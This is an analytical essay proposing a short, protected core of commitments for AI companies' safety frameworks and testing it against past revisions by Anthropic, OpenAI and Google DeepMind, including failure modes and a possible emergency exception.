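The outside review of looser capability thresholds could also cover tests and safeguards. The company would submit any change that it couldn't show to be at least as protective. METR published its two reviews of the August report 67 and 83 days after the report came out, so a 30-day deadline may be realistic only for narrow questions. The company should have no power to suppress a review's findings. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review, although Jurkovic and colleagues say that it made no redactions and that they expect different terms in future.

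Reviews on fixed dates can catch mistakes that everyone missed when the company loosened a rule. The company would write down what would prove the looser rule wrong and when it will check. In version 2.1 of its policy, Anthropic promised to reconsider all its capability thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of required safeguards. That promise was useful, but a company could delay such a review by delaying the new safeguards. A review with a fixed date is harder to postpone.

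### An easy case: the testing interval

Anthropic's change from testing every three months to every six would fail a literal requirement that revisions be at least as protective, since a model can improve more between tests. A written comparison would show why the loss of protection was small. Staff still had to run tests whenever effective compute grew fourfold, so the longer interval mattered only for improvements made after pretraining.

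The comparison would also have to weigh the quality of tests against their frequency. Suppose a rushed test has a 60% chance of detecting a dangerous ability and a thorough one has a 90% chance. Two rushed tests in six months would have an 84% chance of detecting it if their errors were independent (1 − 0.4 × 0.4). The chance would be only 60% if the second test repeated the first one's errors, which is likely when the same team uses the same methods. A single thorough test would be more likely to detect the ability in both cases, although it might do so up to three months later.

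A reviewer could have approved this change quickly, but should have set a date for reviewing it again. Soon after October 2024, developers began to get much of their progress from reinforcement learning after pretraining, the stage for which Anthropic had lengthened the gap. By the spring of 2025, a reviewer would have had good reason to ask whether six months was still safe. Anthropic's 30-day deadline for analysing unusually risky internal models now covers the most worrying cases.

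### A hard case: the insiders

The insider exclusion fails the test of equal protection, because the new standard required protection against fewer people. Whether the change raises or lowers total expected harm depends on how the risks compare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that jailbreaks account for 90 units of expected harm, theft by sophisticated insiders for 2 and other thefts for 8. If dropping the insider requirement doubles the harm from those insiders, the total rises from 100 to 102. But if the company moves the freed staff to jailbreak defence and they reduce the harm from jailbreaks by 3%, the total falls to 99.3.

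So the change reduces risk only if insider theft was a small part of the problem and the company put the saved effort to better use. Anthropic argued for the first condition in its change log but did not mention the second. If insiders had accounted for 20 units, the freed staff would have had to cut the harm from jailbreaks by more than a fifth to offset the change.

An outside reviewer could have asked how many employees had access to the weights, how the company monitored them, and what its security staff would do instead, and Anthropic could have answered in confidence. If the old standard had stayed in force during the review and Anthropic did not yet meet it, the company would have had to go through the 30-day stop and declare that a required safeguard was missing before it released Claude Opus 4. That would have been a real burden for a change that may well have been correct, but the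 delay would have lasted only weeks, and the company could have avoided most of it by proposing the change in March.

### When a company may only tighten

A rule that never allowed loosening would need no reviewers, but it would waste a lot of effort. To meet its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic limited how much data can leave its network, so that the very large files holding a model's weights would be hard to steal. Karnofsky thought this was a reasonable bet, but he worried that the focus on weights had drawn effort away from ordinary security work across the company, and he took some of the blame for encouraging that focus. Under a tighten-only rule, Anthropic would have to keep those limits at full strength even if it became convinced that the same engineers could prevent more harm elsewhere.

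The rule would also require staff to keep running saturated tests, which take time and from which they learn almost nothing. And if the laboratory trial eventually showed that models give novices little real help with weapons, Anthropic would still have to run classifiers that sometimes block legitimate users.

A company will hesitate to adopt a safeguard it can never remove. OpenAI might have taken much longer to make its costly token-level monitoring mandatory if it could never have switched to a cheaper method.

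Most of these problems shrink if the rule applies to the overall protection against each danger, and if a reviewer can approve less protection when the danger turns out to be smaller. Anthropic could then remove its limits on outgoing data once other controls made theft at least as difficult. But a company could replace a precise control with a vague improvement and claim that the two are equivalent. To prevent this, the company should have to name the test that the new set of safeguards must pass, and publish the result, before it removes anything.

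## Drafting a permanent core and testing it on past revisions

Most of a framework should stay open to revision, so a permanent core can be short. The illustrative draft below assumes a company with a body like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). It would be strongest in the company's charter, among the powers attached to the trust's share.

### An illustrative core

1. **Safeguards.** The Company shall keep stronger safeguards for a more dangerous model than for a less dangerous one. If it changes a threshold, or the safeguards that go with a threshold, the old rule and the new rule both apply until the Reviewer accepts the change in a published report.
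2. **Stop.** If the Company cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, and neither a required safeguard nor an equally strong substitute is in place, it shall not release that model, or train any model at least as capable, for 30 days in which it would otherwise have done so. The Trust may extend the stop.
3. **Declaration.** Before the Company goes ahead with such a model without a safeguard that it requires, plans or recommends at that threshold, it shall publish which safeguard is missing and why it is going ahead.
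4. **Changes.** At least 30 days before a change to its safety rules takes effect, the Company shall publish the new text and identify every commitment that the change removes or weakens. For each one it shall quote the old wording, describe a case in which the old wording required more, say what it has learned since, and name any replacement. It may withhold only details that would create a security risk, and shall say that it has done so.
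5. **Consent.** If a change removes or weakens a power of the Trust, or a promise to delay training or release for longer than clause 2 requires, it takes effect only with the Trust's consent.
6. **Protection.** Nobody may remove or weaken clauses 1 to 6, whether by amending, replacing, moving or reinterpreting them. If the Company, the Trust or an employee asks, a panel that the Trust appoints shall decide within 14 days whether a change does so, and shall resolve real doubt against the Company.

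"The Trust" means the LTBT, or a successor that is independent of management and that the Trust has approved. "The Reviewer" is an expert body chosen by the Trust that has no financial interest in the Company. If it has not reported after 60 days, the Trust chooses another. "Safety rules" are all documents, whatever their titles, in which the Company sets out how it will limit catastrophic risks.

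### The choice of words

In clause 2, "cannot rule out" puts the burden of proof on the company. Anthropic did the same in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). If its staff could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, the company would act as though the model had crossed it. Since version 3.0, a model counts as crossing the threshold for automated research only if Anthropic determines that it has. If Anthropic is unsure, it may therefore no longer have to apply stronger safeguards.

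The words "equally strong substitute" come from the interim measures in the same version. For example, if a model gave dangerous answers on one subject, the company could switch users to a weaker model for that subject until the proper safeguard was ready. Without these words, the company would have to stop even when it had a temporary fix that worked just as well.

Clause 3 covers safeguards that the company "requires, plans or recommends" because version 3.0 turned several requirements into plans for the company or recommendations for the industry. If clause 3 covered only requirements, a company could avoid it by making the same change. The stop in clause 2 covers only requirements, because a company that had to stop work when its own recommendations weren't met would soon recommend less.

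Each of the four verbs in clause 6 names a way around a ban on amendment. The clause also protects itself, which Germany's Article 79(3) does not do expressly.

I have left out everything that a company is likely to need to correct: numbers, tests, testing intervals, particular safeguards, the list of dangers, and rules on which employees may read what. I also left out pauses longer than 30 days and conditions about rivals. A company can still promise these things elsewhere in its framework. The core has no preamble about responsible development, because a company could cite those aims to excuse a breach of the clauses.

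### Ten revisions

Suppose Anthropic had adopted this core with the first version of its policy in September 2023 and then tried to make the same eight revisions. If a revision removed a duty of the kind the core protects, I treat it as an attempt to remove that duty from the core.

The table also includes OpenAI's April 2025 revision and Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision, on the assumption that each company had a body like the LTBT. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework. It also tightened the definitions of its other thresholds.

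"Allowed" means the board can approve the revision on its own. "Higher approval" means the old rule stays in force until the Reviewer accepts the change or the Trust consents to it. Nobody can approve a barred revision.

| Revision | Change that decides the verdict | Verdict | Deciding clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Turns the autonomy trigger into a checkpoint and widens the escape clause | Higher approval | 1 and 5 |
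| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | Splits the threshold for automated research | Higher approval | 1 |
| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | Excludes more insiders from the security standard | Higher approval | 1 |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Removes the general promise to pause | Barred as written | 2, protected by 6 |
| Anthropic 3.1, April 2026 | Rewords the threshold for automated research | Higher approval | 1 |
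| Anthropic 3.2, April 2026 | Gives the trust more powers | Allowed | None, beyond notice under 4 |
| Anthropic 3.3, May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for novel weapons | Higher approval | 1 |
| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | Rewords the threshold for automated research again | Higher approval | 1 |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Drops persuasion and lets OpenAI relax its requirements if rivals do | Higher approval | 1 and 5 |
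| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Adds one threshold and rewords others | Higher approval | 1 |

Of the ten revisions, the board could have approved one on its own, eight would have needed higher approval, and the core would have barred one. Clause 4 would also have delayed some of them by up to 30 days.

Eight in ten revisions would have gone to an outside reviewer, but most of the individual changes in them would have passed without review. Anthropic's change log lists about thirty changes in the seven revisions other than the rewrite, and about nine of them alter an existing threshold or a required safeguard. In version 3.4, only one of the five listed changes does so.

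Reviews could still overlap. If the Reviewer had taken the full 60 days to review the new threshold in version 3.0, it would have finished on 25 April 2026, but Anthropic reworded the same threshold on 2 April. For just over three weeks, the company would have had to obey three definitions of automated research at once. The Reviewer could avoid this by dropping its review of the superseded wording and comparing the newest wording directly with the last one it accepted.

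Clause 4 would have drawn attention to at least two changes. In its log, Anthropic describes eleven "most notable" changes under version 2.0 but omits the wider escape clause, which let the company lower its safeguards because of a competitor. The second change was to the test for dramatic acceleration. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the test was whether the trend "could lead to even greater acceleration". Version 3.4 changed this to "seems likely to lead", which is harder to satisfy. Anthropic explained at length why it would not count steady progress, but left readers to find the new wording in the redline.

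### Where a judge could disagree

Version 3.0 is the most disputable case. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), like versions 2.0 and 2.2, opened with a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, which Anthropic dropped in version 3.0. On a strict reading, this removed the unconditional 30-day stop along with the longer pause. On a lenient one, clause 2 would have survived because the new policy never forbids a stop, and the Trust could have approved the rest. I think the strict reading is better, because the company wrote that it could not commit to its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally, and clause 2 is a unilateral commitment. But Anthropic could have fixed the problem by keeping the 30-day stop in the new document.

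The same version may not satisfy clause 1, which requires stronger protections for novel weapons than for known ones. Anthropic plans protections for novel weapons that are "at least as strong" and cover a wider set of uses. A judge could decide that the wider coverage makes the protections stronger overall, or that a classifier of equal strength is no stronger for covering more subjects. I would accept the first reading if the added uses included the most likely routes to a novel weapon, as Anthropic says it intends.

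A judge could also decide either way on the escape clauses. I have assumed that Anthropic and OpenAI would have to submit each actual reduction in safeguards to the Reviewer. If a judge thought that a standing permission to relax safeguards weakened clause 1 by itself, version 2.0 and OpenAI's revision would both be barred.

Version 3.3 shows why a Reviewer must read a whole definition. Before that version, a weapon counted as novel only if it could cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Anthropic made the threshold stricter by lowering this to damage comparable to or worse than COVID-19, but also loosened it by adding a requirement that the model replace a scarce specialist.

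A judge who took the lenient view throughout would count version 2.1 and Google DeepMind's revision as mostly additions. That judge would allow three revisions, send seven for higher approval and bar none. A strict judge would allow one, send six for higher approval and bar three.

### A stricter core

Now replace clause 2 with an unconditional promise to pause:

> The Company shall not release a model that may have crossed a threshold, or train any model at least as capable, until every required safeguard is in place.

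How much this changes depends on whether loosening a threshold or a safeguard counts as weakening the pause. It does on a broad reading, because the company will have to pause less often, but not on a narrow one, because the words of the promise stay the same.

| Revision | Draft core | Stricter core, narrow reading | Stricter core, broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0 | Higher approval | Barred | Barred |
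| Anthropic 2.1 | Higher approval | Higher approval | Higher approval |
| Anthropic 2.2 | Higher approval | Higher approval | Barred |
| Anthropic 3.0 | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| Anthropic 3.1, 3.3 and 3.4 | Higher approval | Higher approval | Barred |
| Anthropic 3.2 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Higher approval | Barred | Barred |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Higher approval | Higher approval | Higher approval |
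| **Number barred** | **1** | **3** | **7** |

On the narrow reading, two verdicts change, both because of escape clauses. Many supporters of a pause would call that a success. But the stricter core would also have blocked the interim measures in version 2.0, because the promise requires every listed safeguard and allows no substitutes. Anthropic would have had to stop training even if it had moved the model's weights to an isolated network that protected them just as well.

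The broad reading would have blocked more of the useful revisions. These include version 3.3, which lowered the threshold for how much harm a weapon must do, and version 3.4, which settled a real ambiguity about steady progress. It would also have blocked the narrower insider standard in version 2.2. Anthropic then could not have released Claude Opus 4 until it could stop skilled employees with access to the weights from stealing them, though some readers will think that would have been a good thing.

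A company could still publish the harmless parts of a barred revision separately. Anthropic, for example, could have introduced Risk Reports in February 2026 and kept its promise to pause. The lasting drawback of the stricter core is therefore that it would prevent changes to the commitments themselves, such as corrections to a bad threshold.

The two cores would have differed most on 10 November 2026, when Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for automated research. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had probably not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" (quoted in Zinner). Under the draft core, that uncertainty would have been enough to apply clause 3, which would have required Anthropic to publish either a strong argument that it met its own recommendations for the industry or a list of what was missing. If Anthropic still lacked a required safeguard,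 clause 2 would also have stopped further training for 30 days, less than the six weeks Anthropic later chose.

Under the stricter core, version 3.0 would never have taken effect, and the requirements of version 2.2 would still have applied. For dramatic acceleration, Anthropic required at least its ASL-4 security standard, meant to prevent theft by state-level attackers, and expected that it might need more. Anthropic had not yet written the ASL-4 standard in detail, so it would have had to stop training until it had defined the standard and met it, which would have given it a strong incentive to make the standard lenient.

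### How the core could fail

#### Replacement

The crudest way to escape the core is to publish a new framework without it. Clause 6 forbids this, and anyone could notice the omission by searching the new document for the core's six paragraphs.

A company could also keep its old framework but stop using it. According to EconoTimes, the framework that Anthropic plans for January 2027 will treat the speed of research separately from the safeguards for particular models. The distinction is sensible, but if executives later decided on releases under the new framework alone, the RSP could remain unamended and have no effect. The first sign would be release announcements and Risk Reports that no longer mentioned the RSP's thresholds.

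#### Relocation

Companies can also move a duty to a document that is easier to change. Anthropic has put some of its plans for automated research in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it can revise without the board approval required to change the RSP. If Anthropic fails to reach a goal, it promises only to "strive to avoid" lowering the goal for that reason.

Anthropic met its target for finding jailbreaks in October and then removed it from the roadmap. The RSP still lists that level of testing among the company's plans, but according to a footnote, the list only summarises commitments made elsewhere. This leaves a small gap, because it is unclear whether Anthropic must keep its testing at that level. The removal looks like tidying up, since the company archived the old wording. Clause 4 would still have applied under the core's broad definition of "safety rules", and Anthropic would have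 had to say what replaced the goal.

#### Vagueness

Reviewing version 3.0, Mowshowitz described its fundamental design principle as flexibility. The draft core shares some of this weakness, since people can argue at length about whether one safeguard is "stronger" than another.

A drafter can test for this by writing down, for each clause, something a real company might do that would clearly breach it. For clause 1, a company might release a model over the higher weapons threshold with the same protections it used for a model over the lower one. If the drafter can't think of an example, the clause needs rewording.

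If a clause never makes the company do anything after it is adopted, that is a sign the clause is too vague. The company should publish a yearly list of each time a clause applied. If clause 2 led to no stops in two years while models became much more capable, either the safeguards were always ready or nobody was applying the clause. The outside review Anthropic commissions about once a year would not settle which, because it covers procedure and "not substantive outcomes".

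#### A reviewer who never objects

Eight of the ten revisions depend on the Reviewer, the Trust or both, so a Reviewer who is afraid to refuse would do more damage than any poor wording. METR published its view that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold, which is the best evidence that outside reviewers will disagree with a company that gives them access. But METR was commenting on a report and could not block anything, so a Reviewer whose refusal would delay a launch will face more pressure than METR did.

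A record without objections gives little reason to doubt the Reviewer until it covers many proposals. Suppose an honest Reviewer would reject one proposal in three. It would still accept three in a row about 30% of the time, but eight in a row only about 4%. The lack of objections could also mean that the company has learned to propose only what the Reviewer will accept, which is a good outcome but looks the same from outside. The Reviewer should therefore publish any changes it requested to the proposals it accepted.

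The company may also try to hide an objection, so the Reviewer needs at least the right METR had with Anthropic. Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's review, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended on the missing material.

Anthropic already rules out as Reviewer any team whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on it and similar companies. The Trust should also rule out the company's own models, because their reviews may find mistakes but cannot be independent. Anthropic's August report, for example, included a section on Claude's review of the misalignment assessment.

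#### Open defiance

A company may break the core when obeying it costs too much. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it went public on 19 November 2026, at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion. If its 10 November announcement had triggered the 30-day stop, the stop would have covered the share sale. A 1% fall in that valuation would be $15 billion, or 15,000 times the maximum fine for one violation of California's SB 53. Investors might not have minded the stop, since the shares rose when Anthropic later announced its six-week delay, but executives could not have known that beforehand.

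Criticism alone may not deter a company either. The day before the sale, the Center for AI Safety, which publishes the newsletter, released a statement about Anthropic's risk-taking. Hiscott and Hendrycks count more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates. The sale still set a record, but the signatories objected to Anthropic's whole strategy. Investors might react differently to proof that the company had broken its own charter.

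Employees would usually notice defiance first. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from publicly raising safety concerns. It also promises to tell the board promptly about a confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk, but says only that it "may" tell the public. A company that adopts the core should change "may" to "shall". The evaluators working inside Anthropic, who Johnson says also include the consulting firm Accenture, could also help if they were free to disclose a breach publicly.

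After that, the remedies depend on the charter. The trustees could replace directors, and the parties with a right to sue could ask a court to enforce the clause. A company could still break an unamendable clause, but its executives could not change the rule first and then comply with the new version.

### An emergency exception

The draft core probably needs a general exception, which it currently lacks. A company might discover an attack that only its newest model could stop, or a spy exploiting a rule the company could not change for 30 days. But Anthropic's escape clause went from covering a rogue state to covering any careless competitor in thirteen months, so a drafter has to expect pressure to broaden the wording of any exception.

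Germany's Weimar constitution of 1919 is the standard warning about emergency exceptions. Article 48 let the president issue emergency decrees, and parliament could demand their repeal. When it did so in July 1930, the president dissolved parliament and issued the decree again. In 1932 he issued about sixty decrees, and parliament passed five laws. Decrees became the usual way to legislate partly because the president could dissolve the parliament that was supposed to check them.

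A seventh clause could read:

> **Emergency.** If waiting would probably cause serious harm to the public or a serious breach of security, the Company may suspend clause 2, or the notice period in clause 4, for up to 30 days. It shall announce the suspension the same day and explain it as fully as security allows. The suspension ends after seven days unless the Trust confirms it. Afterwards the Company shall complete any missed days of the stop and, if it has released the model, withdraw it for that time. The Company may not use the same grounds twice. Neither a rival's progress nor a loss of revenue counts as an emergency.

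Clause 6 would also have to protect this clause, because otherwise the company could widen it. The draft has the Trust confirm the suspension because the board can't dismiss the trustees, whereas Weimar's president could dissolve parliament.

The duty to serve the missed days matters most, because it means that a suspension only postpones the stop. A company that invents an emergency to meet a launch date must take the product off the market soon afterwards. In a real emergency, a company would usually accept this condition. It could give the model to defenders during an attack and withdraw it when the attack ends.

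The ban on citing a rival's progress will be the hardest part to keep. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and many people would call that prospect an emergency. But it is always a reason to hurry, so the company could use an exception that covered it at any time. If a hostile state were actually using AI to attack, the company could cite the attack itself.

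Trustees may struggle to judge such a claim within a week, especially if the evidence is classified. The federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence could advise them on whether an emergency is real. Johnson names it as the body Amodei has in mind for decisions on pauses. The trustees should still make the final decision, because a government may want the model for its own purposes.

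The exception is more likely to remain rare if the rule it suspends is easy to obey. A company facing a 30-day stop can usually wait, and by waiting it avoids an awkward announcement and a later withdrawal. Under the stricter core, it might face a pause of a year or more. Its leaders would then have a strong reason to claim an emergency, and the trustees would have to refuse them repeatedly.
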